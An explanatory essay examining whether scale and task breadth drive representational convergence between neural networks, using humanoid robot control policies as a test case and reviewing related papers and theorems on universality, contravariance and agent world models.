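# Scale and Task Breadth as Conditions for Representational Convergence: The Evidence from Robot Control Policies

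## The hypothesis, its stated limits, and what would refute it

The platonic representation hypothesis holds that artificial neural networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow and learn from more varied data and tasks, even when different people train them on different kinds of data for different purposes. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) named the claim and gave it its usual form. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows that real objects cast on a wall. Images and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis proposes that networks trained on either one recover the same statistical structure of the world behind them.

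Most of the evidence in 2024 came from vision and language. Robots are a harder case, because many of the networks that control them are tiny by comparison and learn a single skill, such as walking. If two such networks have little in common internally, the hypothesis might be wrong, or it might be unaffected, because it concerns large networks with broad training. Deciding between these readings requires attention to exactly what the hypothesis claims and which networks are compared.

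### Representations, alignment and control policies

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer is a row of units, and each unit computes one number from the previous layer's numbers, using weights that training adjusts. When the input is a photograph, the list of numbers that a given layer produces, a vector, is the network's representation of the photograph at that layer. In symbols, a representation is a function f that assigns a vector f(x) to each input x.

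Comparing two networks number by number makes no sense, since the seventeenth unit of one has no reason to correspond to the seventeenth unit of the other, and the two layers may not even be the same width. Researchers compare relations among inputs instead. For every pair of inputs x and y they compute the inner product K(x, y) = ⟨f(x), f(y)⟩, which is large when the network treats the two as similar. The full set of these values is the network's kernel. Alignment is the degree to which two kernels agree, or in plainer terms the degree to which two networks agree on which inputs resemble each other. (Elsewhere in AI the word means agreement with human values. That sense plays no part here.)

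Huh and colleagues mostly measure alignment with a mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each input, the score is the fraction of its k nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. If k is 10 and the networks share four neighbours, the score for that input is 0.4. The score for the pair of networks is the average over all inputs, and it reaches 1 only if every neighbourhood matches. Convergence is a rise in alignment between separately trained networks as some condition increases, such as their size or the number of tasks they are trained on. A single high score therefore does not show convergence, which requires a comparison between at least two settings.

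A control policy is a network that repeatedly maps a robot's observations to motor commands as the robot moves. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion*, trained thousands of these policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints. Their walking policy takes 99 numbers as input, including the position and velocity of each joint, a gravity reading, the previous action and the commanded velocity. Two hidden layers of 128 units each process these numbers, and an output layer produces 29 commands, one per joint. The network has 33,053 parameters (its adjustable weights and offsets). The smallest model in *Convergence Without Understanding*, a 2026 study of language models, has 1.5 billion parameters, about 45,000 times as many.

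The walking policy learned by trial and error in simulation, using 4,096 simulated robots in parallel, and it completes its task in more than 99% of simulated trials. It is competent, but it is a narrow policy, which here means a control policy trained for a single task on a single robot body. The walking policy's representation of a moment in the walk is the 128 numbers in one of its hidden layers at that moment.

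### The claim and its test on 78 vision models

The empirical part of the hypothesis is that alignment between networks increases with model size and with the diversity of data and tasks. The more ambitious part is that this trend ends in a statistical model of the reality that generates all the data. *Reality and Practice*, a philosophical reply, accepts the first part and rejects the second, arguing that the mathematics only compares relations among data points and needs no ideal object behind them. The trend is the part that matters for robot policies. Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect it, chiefly that many tasks leave fewer workable solutions and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one.

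Their main test within a single kind of data used 78 vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches. These ranged in size from "tiny" to "giant" and were trained by several methods. Eleven were ResNet-50s, a convolutional design, trained on two photographic collections and nine synthetic ones. Another 49 were ResNet-18s, a smaller convolutional design, each trained on a different set of realistic or synthetic images. The last was an untrained ResNet-50 with random weights.

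The team measured each model's competence by counting how many of 19 image-classification tasks a simple classifier could solve from the model's representations. A task counted as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best performance that any of the 78 models achieved on it. To measure alignment, the team ran 1,000 photographs of places through every model and computed nearest-neighbour scores with k = 10. They then grouped the models by the number of tasks solved and averaged the alignment within each group. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. The weak models differed from the strong ones and from each other, a pattern that earlier researchers had named after the opening of *Anna Karenina*, which says that happy families are all alike.

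This is good evidence for a trend but much less helpful for identifying what drives it, because size, data and competence rose together across the pool. The giant transformers had more parameters than the ResNet-18s and also learned from larger and more natural image collections. The 49 ResNet-18s offer a partial check, since any differences in alignment among models of the same size must come from something other than parameter count, most obviously their training images. But the published grouping sorts all 78 models by competence and does not hold any one factor constant.

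The 19 tasks also measure how useful a model's representations are after training, whereas the claim about breadth is that having to solve many tasks with different demands during training causes convergence. A model trained on one objective can still do well on many later tests. The 78-model study therefore shows that generally useful representations resemble each other, which is close to the claim about breadth but does not show that training on more tasks causes the resemblance.

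### The limits that the 2024 paper sets

Huh and colleagues write that their argument "only holds for intelligences that are optimized to perform well on *many* tasks." They give the example of a system that predicts protein structure and one that keeps a car in its lane, which may have very little in common. A special-purpose system may be able to use shortcuts, or effective representations that have little to do with the wider world, and these can be more efficient. A walking policy with 33,053 parameters is a clear example of such a system.

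They observed that robotics, as of 2024, had no standard way to represent the state of the world comparable to those for images and text, and they did not yet see the same level of convergence there. They partly blamed hardware, because robots are expensive and slow, which limits both the quantity and the diversity of training data. If they are right that scarce and uniform data held convergence back, then convergence should appear as robot data becomes plentiful and varied.

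*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) bears on that remark. It studied networks that predict the result of an action in a simulated environment, which a planner then uses to choose actions. Li and colleagues trained predictors of identical design on top of different frozen image encoders, in five environments that included mazes, block pushing and rope handling. Over ten passes through the data, the predictors with transformer-based encoders moved toward a common geometry, but the one with a ResNet encoder did not. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to architecture. Poor competence is a rival explanation, since the ResNet version was the worst planner in four of the five environments. In the PointMaze environment, though, it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer versions, and its alignment was still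 the lowest. The study suggests that convergence can occur in robot-like settings, but it tested predictors rather than control policies. It also leaves the roles of size and breadth open, because it increased only training time and confined each predictor to one environment.

Another limit that matters for robots is that networks cannot converge fully if their inputs carry different information. A walking policy that senses only its own body cannot detect the colour of a cup, so no amount of training will bring its representations into full agreement with those of a camera-driven arm. Huh and colleagues suggest that the information two inputs share and the capacity of each model limit how closely the models can align.

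The other limit concerns degree. When Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models, using captions and the matching pictures, alignment rose steadily with competence but reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. At that score, the two networks shared, on average, fewer than two of ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment with noise or weak alignment with most of the differences unexplained. The scores are also disputed. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the convergence is confined to local neighbourhoods, while Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the question of global convergence remains open. Because there is no agreed line between weak and strong alignment, "narrow policies converge weakly" can only mean that they converge more weakly than some other networks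 measured in the same way.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Reports of shared representations in robotics rest on different kinds of comparison, and they do not support the same conclusions.

A same-task comparison compares networks trained separately on the same task. Usually the networks differ only in their seed, the random number that determines the initial weights and the sampling during training. Cheng and colleagues compared G1 policies trained on the same motion with different seeds. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how closely two sets of pairwise similarities agree, from 0 to 1. Pairs of policies scored between 0.92 and 0.94.

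A cross-task comparison uses networks trained on different tasks or kinds of data. The same team compared policies for walking, dancing and a spinning kick and found scores between 0.69 and 0.82. Two random weight matrices score about 0.5 on this measure, so policies for different motions are more similar than chance, though clearly less similar than policies for the same motion.

To get these figures, Cheng and colleagues applied CKA to the weights of the first layer rather than to the network's activity, so they did not strictly measure alignment as defined above. One would also expect the first layer to be the most similar across policies, because it connects directly to the same joint sensors in each one. Deeper layers could be much less similar.

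A within-model comparison measures how similarly one network represents two domains. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) studied π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which is a robot policy built on a network already trained on images and text. They gave it videos of people doing household jobs alongside recordings of robots doing similar ones. In versions without robot pretraining, the human and robot data formed separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot of the model's representations. As the pretraining covered more scenes, tasks and robot bodies, the clusters overlapped more, and the robot benefited more from the human videos. This suggests that breadth produces general representations, but the overlap is a visual impression from a plot, and one model could unify two domains in a way that no other model shares.

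The comparisons also differ in what a positive result would show. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that models trained on the same data might agree only because they have learned the same quirks of that data. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is better evidence that they represent something in the world, and agreement across entirely different kinds of data is better still. For robots, two seeds of a walking policy may agree only because they share a simulator, a reward and a body. Agreement between a walking policy and a dancing policy is stronger evidence, although the shared body could still account for much of it.

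### What weak convergence would contradict

The argument against shared features from narrow policies runs as follows.

1. If neural networks learn the same features whatever their size and training, then separately trained narrow policies have strongly aligned representations.
2. Separately trained narrow policies have only weakly aligned representations.
3. Therefore neural networks do not learn the same features whatever their size and training.

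The argument is valid. The trouble lies in how much its conclusion denies, which comes down to the words "whatever their size and training".

Universality is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same internal features. It comes from interpretability research, which examines the insides of networks to work out how they compute. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) state it as "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a direction in a layer's activity that responds to something in the input, such as a curve, and a circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them. This version of the claim, unconditional universality, has no condition on network size or task breadth, so taken literally it covers the G1 walking policy.

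Olah and colleagues labelled that sentence speculative, said that they saw value in stating a strong version that might prove false, and called their own evidence anecdotal. They had seen detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture in several vision networks of different designs, including some trained to recognise places instead of objects. They suspected that universality was true, but also described an intermediate possibility in which only some lessons carry over from one model to another.

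Later statements of the hypothesis add conditions, but mostly not scale or task breadth. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, restrict the claim to models trained on similar tasks. They also distinguish a strong form, in which the same features and circuits appear every time, from a weak form, in which networks share underlying principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines strong universality for networks with similar tasks, data and training techniques. Neither definition mentions model size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, is the first to include it, stating that the degree of convergence depends on model size, architecture and training data.

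What a robot result can refute depends on how the hypothesis is worded. If two walking policies differ internally even though only their seeds were different, that counts against the claim in *Zoom In* and equally against strong universality as the 2023 and 2024 papers define it, because the tasks, data and techniques were the same. If walking policies trained from different seeds match but differ from a kicking policy, that counts against the claim in *Zoom In* but not against the versions restricted to similar tasks. Neither result would count against the hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, a form of conditional universality, because it concerns large, broadly trained networks and these policies are small and narrowly trained.

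Readers sometimes drop the condition. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes the platonic hypothesis as a universal statement that any method of representation learning will arrive at the same shared representation, up to some transformation. Weak convergence in narrow policies would refute that statement, but the 2024 paper defends a weaker claim.

Whether weak convergence in narrow policies supports the conditional claim depends on how the claim is read. Huh and colleagues say that special-purpose systems might not converge. That statement allows for either outcome, so weak convergence is consistent with it but does not support it. They also say that alignment increases as models take on more data and more tasks, which implies that narrow policies should be less aligned than broad ones of the same size. Weak alignment among narrow policies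 would support this prediction only if measurements also showed stronger alignment among broad policies.

Premise 2 also needs checking before anyone relies on it. The same-task scores of 0.92 to 0.94 for G1 policies don't indicate weak convergence, though the deeper layers may differ. If narrow policies agree closely at every layer, the argument against unconditional universality loses its evidence. That would also be a problem for the graded prediction, because alignment that is already near its maximum can't increase much.

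### Can the claim fail?

A sceptic will notice that the condition makes the hypothesis easy to defend. Supporters can count agreement between two networks as evidence for it and attribute any disagreement to the networks being too small or too narrowly trained. If that explanation is always available, no observation could ever count against the hypothesis, and we learn nothing about networks from it.

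The worry has some basis in the literature. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that their agreement was strongest on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Randomly initialised models were even more alike than trained ones. The paper concludes that the results "do not refute" the platonic hypothesis "but constrain its scope". These models are large and broadly trained, so it is fair to ask what result would have refuted the hypothesis. When the ResNet failed to converge, Li and colleagues added compatible architecture as a condition.

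Something similar has happened to universality in small networks. An earlier study found that networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) seemed to learn different circuits for the same task. In response, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reported that, under certain conditions, the representations of all those networks share a common geometry. This response is better than simply exempting the counterexample, because it came with new measurements that could have contradicted it. But it changed the meaning of "the same" after the counterexample had appeared.

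Phillip Isola, the senior author of the 2024 paper, told Quanta Magazine that science tries to find universals, and that commonalities explain more than differences. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher who advised three of the paper's four authors, thinks the paper is wrong and that the differences are more revealing. Isola's attitude is reasonable when looking for a law, but it is a poor way to test one because it gives failures less weight than successes.

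A hypothesis with conditions is still testable if we can check the conditions without looking at the result. "Water boils at 100 °C at sea-level pressure" is testable because we can measure the pressure with a barometer, without watching the water. The equivalent for networks has two parts.

Scale and breadth must be measured independently of alignment. For scale, parameters and hours of training data can be counted separately, before anyone computes a similarity score. Breadth is harder to measure because tasks do not come in natural units. Walking at one metre per second and walking at 1.1 can be listed as two tasks, but they are nearly the same task in practice. A definition of task difficulty in *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) could help. For a given network design and permitted error, difficulty is the smallest number of units in a layer whose nonlinear behaviour the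 network must use to solve the task. This definition does not refer to alignment. Adding a near-copy of an old task should barely change the number, while adding a task with new demands should raise it. Computing it exactly would require a search over all possible networks, so an experimenter would have to estimate it, for instance by shrinking a network until it fails.

The hypothesis also requires alignment to rise when either scale or task breadth increases and the other is held fixed. Researchers could test this with one robot body, one set of sensors and one fixed set of test observations. To test breadth, they would train several seeds of a network on a single task, several more on five tasks with different demands, and several more on 25, all with the same number of parameters. Every network would have to solve all of its tasks, since Huh and colleagues state in advance that the hypothesis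 exempts networks that have run out of capacity. If alignment between seeds stayed flat or fell as tasks were added, the claim about breadth would be wrong for this kind of network. To test size, researchers would hold the tasks fixed and enlarge the network, with enough data for the larger sizes. If alignment stayed flat or fell, the claim about size would be wrong.

A defender who answered that 25 tasks are still too few would have to give up part of the original argument. Huh and colleagues claim that fewer representations are competent for N tasks than for any smaller number M, and they set no threshold below which the claim lapses. A small increase in breadth might produce a rise in convergence too slight to detect, so one null result at low numbers of tasks would be weak evidence against the hypothesis, but a series of null results over a wide range would be hard to explain away.

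The table sets out what each position predicts for separately trained networks, compared on the same inputs.

| | Narrow (one task) | Broad (many tasks with different demands) |
|---|---|---|
| **Small** | Unconditional universality: strong alignment. Conditional universality: the weakest alignment of the four cells. Example: the G1 walking policy. | Unconditional: strong alignment. Conditional: stronger than small and narrow, provided that the network can solve all its tasks. |
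| **Large** | Unconditional: strong alignment. Conditional: stronger than small and narrow, provided that there is enough data. | Unconditional: strong alignment. Conditional: the strongest alignment of the four cells. Example: π0.5. |

The conditional and unconditional claims both predict strong alignment between large, broad networks, so finding it there would not distinguish them. They differ on small, narrow networks, where weak alignment would refute the unconditional claim. Comparing the two cells that hold an example, a walking policy and a vision-language-action model, is a poor test of the conditional claim because the models differ in nearly everything, including parameters, data, tasks and sensors. Vision-language-action models also start from the weights of an existing vision-language model. Two built on the same one are therefore partly copies, and their agreement would be little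 evidence about separately trained networks.

The cells without examples are the informative ones, because a small network trained on many tasks isolates the effect of breadth, and a large network trained on one task isolates the effect of size. The theorems of Yamins and Nayebi concern minimal networks, which have no more units than a hard task requires. Under the conditions they set, two minimal networks whose outputs match must also match in their earlier layers. Small networks just big enough for their many tasks might therefore align with each other better than large networks with spare units do. Huh and colleagues predict the opposite, that added size increases alignment. If small controllers trained on many tasks turned out to be the most alike, that would rule out size as a cause of convergence, but not breadth.

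## Arguments that broad tasks and large networks leave fewer solutions

Huh and colleagues base their argument for convergence on how training works. Training searches the functions that a given network design can compute for one that performs well on the data. Most training methods also favour some functions over others, through an explicit penalty or as a side effect of the search. Huh and colleagues offer three hypotheses about how this process could make separately trained networks more alike. The multitask scaling hypothesis is that more tasks and data rule out more functions. The capacity hypothesis is that a larger network can compute more functions, including better ones. The simplicity bias hypothesis is that the preference built into training determines which of the functions that fit the data is found. The first hypothesis concerns the breadth and amount of data, while the other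 two concern the size of the network, so one could be right and the others wrong.

### Task generality

Each task limits which representations will work. A robot arm that sorts blocks by shape can use a representation that ignores colour, but an arm that must also pick ripe tomatoes can't. Huh and colleagues infer that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on many tasks have fewer possible representations to learn.

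A made-up example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose there are a million candidate representations, a tenth of them work for any given task, and the tasks are independent, so a representation that works for one task is no more or less likely to work for another. One task then leaves 100,000 candidates, two leave 10,000 and three leave 1,000.

Three walking speeds leave many more candidates than three independent tasks. Walking at 1 metre per second may again leave 100,000 candidates, but almost any representation good enough for that speed will also work at 1.1. If 90% of the survivors pass at 1.1, and 90% of those pass at 1.2, then 81,000 remain, 81 times as many as after three independent tasks.

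Counting tasks can also understate how tightly a policy is constrained, because a narrow policy's one task may be hard. A single task that admits only one candidate in 10,000 leaves 100 out of a million, fewer than the three independent tasks do. In a related argument, Huh and colleagues treat next-word prediction as a diverse set of tasks, although it is formally a single training objective.

Having fewer solutions does not by itself make them similar. If a million possible solutions are reduced to a thousand, the remaining thousand might closely resemble each other or be as varied as the original million. The average alignment between two of them depends on how varied they are.

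Some of the variety among solutions also remains whatever the task. Shi and colleagues point out that a network that reads its answer from a representation through a final linear layer computes the same outputs if an invertible matrix V transforms the representation and the final layer undoes V. Unlike a rotation, a stretch changes the inner products between the inputs' representations, and therefore the alignment scores. Adding tasks does not remove this variety if each new task has its own linear layer, because that layer can also undo V.

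The argument has another gap when two networks learn different tasks. If one network learns tasks 1 to 3 and the other learns tasks 4 to 6, each has fewer possible solutions than before, but the two sets of solutions may not overlap. They will overlap if all six tasks depend on the same facts about the world. Tasks shared facts in this way in the small artificial world of *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026), where networks trained on disjoint sets of tasks became more aligned as each set grew.

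### Capacity and simplicity bias

The capacity hypothesis assumes that a best representation exists. Small networks may be unable to compute it, so two of them may learn different approximations. Larger networks can compute it, so two of them should both find it, given enough data and a good search.

Fitting a curve with straight segments is similar. Three segments can approximate a smooth curve in several ways that are roughly equally good, whereas any good fit with 300 segments follows the curve closely. But the joints between the 300 segments can still fall in many different places, and a network's internal representation is more like the joints than the curve. Huh and colleagues recognize this problem and ask what would stop a network with a billion parameters from learning an overly complicated representation unlike those of other networks.

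A larger network has more ways of doing the same thing, so size alone would not narrow the set of solutions. Huh and colleagues appeal to simplicity bias, a tendency to find simple fits to the data. Engineers add some of this bias deliberately, for example through weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Deep networks also seem to have some of it without any penalty. Huh and colleagues propose that this tendency grows stronger with size, and their argument about size depends on that proposal.

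The capacity argument also requires small networks to fall short of the best solution. This is plausible for small language models but less so for the G1 walking policy, which almost never fails in simulation despite its small size. Extra capacity could improve that policy only slightly, so any gain in alignment would have to come mainly from simplicity bias.

Whether networks converge can also depend on how they are trained. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) analyses deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of weight matrices with no nonlinear steps. Almost all of the best solutions for such a network are unaligned with each other because, as Shi and colleagues explain, a transformation in one layer can cancel out in the next. But the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, updates the weights in finite steps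 on small random batches of data. This acts roughly like a penalty on large gradients, and the solutions that minimise the penalty are all perfectly aligned. The result holds for networks of different widths and depths, even if one network receives an invertibly transformed version of the other's input.

This proof counts against the view that convergence requires breadth or size, because it uses a single task and the networks need only be wide enough to solve it. Ziyin and Chuang conclude that, in their model, none of the previously proposed mechanisms causes the convergence. If the result held for control policies, the representations of two tiny walking policies would match almost perfectly. However, the proof applies only to linear networks, and it fails if the remaining prediction error depends on the input, as one would expect in a walking robot.

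Shi and colleagues studied a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs and then reconstructs them. Under gradient descent in very small steps, the initial weights permanently affected the geometry of the learned representation. At every finite sample size, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed to within 0.01 on centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between representations, and with unlimited data none of 500 pairs did. This lack of agreement fits Ziyin and Chuang's result, because the penalty they describe shrinks with the step size. With weight decay, agreement became reliable at 4,096 or more training examples.

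Real networks only partly followed the theory. When Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on 250,000 images without weight decay, all 96 pairs agreed on nearest neighbours, contrary to their prediction. Still, the optimiser, step size and weight decay can evidently change alignment for the same task and network. An experiment on task breadth or network size in robot policies therefore has to hold these settings fixed.

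### Where contrastive learners converge

The three pressures are reasons to expect convergence, but not convergence to any particular representation. Huh and colleagues propose a candidate, which they derive for an idealised world.

The derivation models the world as a sequence of discrete events that are observed only indirectly. A camera turns each event into an image, and a writer turns it into a sentence. Within each medium, different events always produce different observations. Two events co-occur if they happen within a fixed time window.

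The learner is contrastive, which means that it learns by telling two kinds of pairs apart. Some pairs are observations that occurred close together, and the others are observations drawn independently from any point in time. The network gives each observation a vector, and it uses the inner product of two vectors as its estimate of the log odds that the pair occurred together. The best possible estimate is, up to a constant,

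K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b co-occur, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. This quantity is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. Suppose that a makes up 1% of all events but 8% of the events near b. The ratio is 8, and its natural logarithm is about 2.1. If a were no more common near b than elsewhere, the ratio would be 1 and the logarithm 0.

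Each event has exactly one image and one sentence, so two images co-occur as often as the events behind them, and so do the two sentences. The pointwise mutual information is therefore the same for images, sentences and events. A vision network and a language network that both learn this quantity perfectly end up with the same kernel, apart from a constant, even though neither was trained on the other's data. To check this on real data, Huh and colleagues compared colour representations learned from images with those learned from text. The two had roughly the same layout, which resembled that of human colour perception.

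The derivation relies on three main assumptions:

- The world consists of discrete events.
- Observations are lossless, so that each one identifies its event.
- The network trains on a contrastive objective of the kind described above.

A walking policy trained by reward violates all three assumptions. The robot's joint angles and velocities vary continuously, and its observations are lossy, since the same joint readings can occur on a dry floor and a wet one. These two violations are matters of degree, and vision models share them to some extent. The third is more serious because the reward depends on how the robot moves, not on whether inner products match co-occurrence statistics. A policy could therefore earn full reward with a kernel very different from pointwise mutual information.

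A further problem, specific to agents, is that a robot's actions affect what it observes next, whereas a photograph collection is the same for every network trained on it. Two policies with different gaits pass through different sequences of states, so even a contrastive learner would find different co-occurrence statistics in their experience.

Even for contrastive learners, the endpoint is less definite than it looks. Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simple model, two standard contrastive objectives lead to representations that agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves. At one setting of the model, squared distances of 1 and 2 under the first objective become about 1.26 and 1.73 under the second. Nearest-neighbour scores would therefore show perfect agreement, while CKA would not. The learners also needed a great deal of data to agree on the order. For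 eight test inputs, none of 96 pairs of learners agreed exactly with up to about 270 million training examples, while 94 did with about 17 billion.

### Contravariance and the units a task requires

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins gave an earlier version of the argument from task generality in a 2024 article on explanation in neuroscience. Their contravariance principle holds that, for an architecture of fixed size, a hard task has fewer solutions than an easy one, and those solutions are more similar to each other. The counting argument addresses only the number of solutions. Cao and Yamins did not formally define "hard" or "similar", but Yamins and Nayebi have since stated and proved a version of the principle as theorems.

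The theorems use two notions of alignment. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) converts one network's activity into the other's without losing information, so each unit of one network can be a mixture of many units of the other. They are strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from their order and scale. Both notions differ from alignment as defined with kernels.

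Yamins and Nayebi measure difficulty by the used-axis budget, m, which is the smallest number of units in a layer that a solution must use. Many networks have rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a graph of the output has a kink at zero. A unit counts as used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its kink and its output affects the next layer.

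The first theorem assumes that two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers. Affine maps can neither create kinks nor remove them. If a unit in network A bends the activity of the next layer at certain inputs, then the next layer of network B must bend at the same inputs, and only one of B's own units can be responsible. So every used unit in A has a partner in B. Since A can't solve the task with fewer than m used units, the share of A's units that have partners is at least

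m / d,

where d is the width of A's layer, meaning its total number of units.

Suppose, for illustration, that a walking task requires a layer to use 20 units. The hidden layers in the G1 walking policy have 128 units each, so the theorem guarantees that a share of 20/128, or about 0.16, will match. In a layer of 512 units, the guaranteed share falls to 0.04. If a harder task required 100 of the 128 units, the guaranteed share would rise to 0.78.

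This theorem does not explain why two networks would be weakly aligned in the first place. Yamins and Nayebi address this by proving a result they call zippering. If two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer, and every layer is minimal, then the layer before it must be strongly aligned, and so on back towards the input. The exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. The name comes from a pattern seen when comparing image classifiers trained from different seeds. Their similarity drops after each nonlinear step and recovers at the next linear one, like the teeth of a zip.

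Minimality is a demanding condition because it excludes redundant units, such as two that compute the same thing and could be merged. According to Yamins and Nayebi, how far real networks satisfy it is an open question. The version of the theorem for approximate matches also weakens with depth, because a mismatch at the output can grow at each layer back toward the input. If the mismatch could triple at each of two layers, the squared error in the bound would be 81 times as large.

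For robot policies, the condition on the last layer may be an even bigger obstacle. A reward usually doesn't determine what a successful policy must output, as labels do for an image classifier. One walking policy might take long, slow strides and another short, quick ones, and both might earn nearly the maximum reward. Their motor commands would then differ by more than an affine map, so the zippering theorem would not apply, and finding different representations in the two policies would not be evidence against it.

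A low CKA score would not refute the theorems either. If two networks have the same set of distinct units, but one has a single copy of a unit and the other has ten, the extra copies change the kernel and can lower CKA. Yamins and Nayebi show that near-perfect CKA implies weak alignment, but weak alignment does not imply near-perfect CKA.

Their results also concern networks that solve the same task. Huh and colleagues make the bolder claim that networks trained on different tasks converge. Yamins and Nayebi say the support for this claim is still mostly empirical, and they expect much weaker agreement between such networks.

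### Extra width on an easy task

The bound m/d appears to conflict with the capacity hypothesis. For a fixed task, m is fixed, so widening the network increases d and lowers the guaranteed share.

The conflict mostly disappears for tasks on which larger networks keep improving. The budget m depends on the acceptable error, and a lower error can require more used units. When a larger language model predicts text better than a smaller one, its additional units are presumably useful, so m can rise along with d. Yamins and Nayebi cite these continuing gains as a reason to think that m/d is often moderate or high in practice. But once a small network has solved an easy task about as well as possible, a larger one can't reduce the error further, so m stays the same while d grows, and the guarantee weakens.

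Large networks trained on easy tasks could still have high alignment, because a lower bound of 0.04 is compatible with any share from 0.04 to 1. In the example above, the theorem guarantees partners for 20 units at either width but does not cover the other 108 or 492. Those spare units might differ at random between seeds, or they might match because the two networks have the same sensors, distribution of initial weights and simplicity bias. Only a share below m/d, in networks that met the theorem's conditions, would contradict the theory.

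The two arguments therefore lead to different, tentative expectations about narrow policies. The capacity hypothesis gives some reason to expect a 512-unit walking policy to be more consistent across seeds than a 128-unit one. Contravariance gives no reason to expect this and is compatible with the opposite. Both arguments imply that harder tasks should lead to more consistent solutions, and Yamins and Nayebi point out that harder tasks have made the dynamics of recurrent networks more similar across seeds.

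### What general agents must represent

These arguments apply to any neural network. Another group of theorems applies specifically to agents and concerns what an agent must have learned about its environment to act well.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can be given many different goals in an environment it observes fully. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The agent need not be perfect, but its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance for every goal. A world model here is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another. Richens and colleagues prove that one can work out such an estimate from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

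√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The error bound is 0.75 for goals of two steps, 0.11 for 50 steps and 0.03 for 500, given a transition that happens half the time and an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. An agent that handles long sequences of goals must therefore have accurate information about its environment somewhere in its policy.

The proof relies on giving the agent choices. Suppose an action succeeds 30% of the time, and the agent must bet on whether 100 attempts will produce more than k successes. A competent agent will bet on "more" when k is well below 30 and on "at most k" when k is well above 30, so the point where it switches reveals the 30% success rate. In a test with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered increasingly accurate models as their agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely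 at some goals.

The theorem is an argument for breadth, since the agent has to be competent across a set of goals, but it does not establish that representations align. It shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, not that the agent uses such a model or how its hidden layers arrange the information. Two agents could contain the same model and still have very different kernels.

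The theorem implies nothing about a single-goal policy, because such a policy provides only one set of choices to examine. If a walking robot always steps to the left after a push from the right, we learn that stepping left works better than the alternatives, but not how often any of these steps would succeed. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. That result doesn't cover walking, where a bad step may cause a fall a second later. Neither theorem determines whether a walking policy contains a rich model of the robot's body or a very limited one.

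Robots rarely observe their environment fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to more realistic conditions, and Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Nayebi's agents bet on what they will observe after a given series of actions, and he requires only that their average regret be low. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible success rate, as a percentage of that rate. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, always betting on it wins 80% of the time and always betting against it wins 20%, a regret of 75%. An agent with a regret of 5% on such bets chooses the wrong side at most about 7% of the time.

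The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. For example, a robot's sensors might give identical readings on a wet floor and a dry one, although the robot slipped a moment earlier in the wet case. If a hard push-off has an 80% chance of causing a slip on the wet floor and a 20% chance on the dry one, a robot that does not remember the earlier slip must make the same bet in both cases, and its average regret will be at least 37.5%. A robot can achieve low regret on this test only if its memory distinguishes the two situations.

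What a robot must remember depends entirely on the tests it has to pass. If its task doesn't depend on whether the floor is wet, it doesn't need to remember the slip. The G1 walking policy keeps no memory of earlier time steps except its previous action, yet it rarely fails, which suggests that its training contained few situations that required more memory.

Nayebi also proves a convergence result for pairs of agents that face the same tests with regret approaching zero. If both agents are minimal, meaning that their memories make no distinctions beyond those the tests require, then their memory states correspond one to one. This is only a weak form of alignment, because the correspondence need not preserve which states are close together. If one agent labels three situations 1, 2 and 3 and the other labels them 7, 4 and 9, the labels correspond perfectly, but the first and third situations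 are farthest apart for one agent and closest together for the other. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems are stronger in this respect, because they specify that the map between minimal networks is linear.

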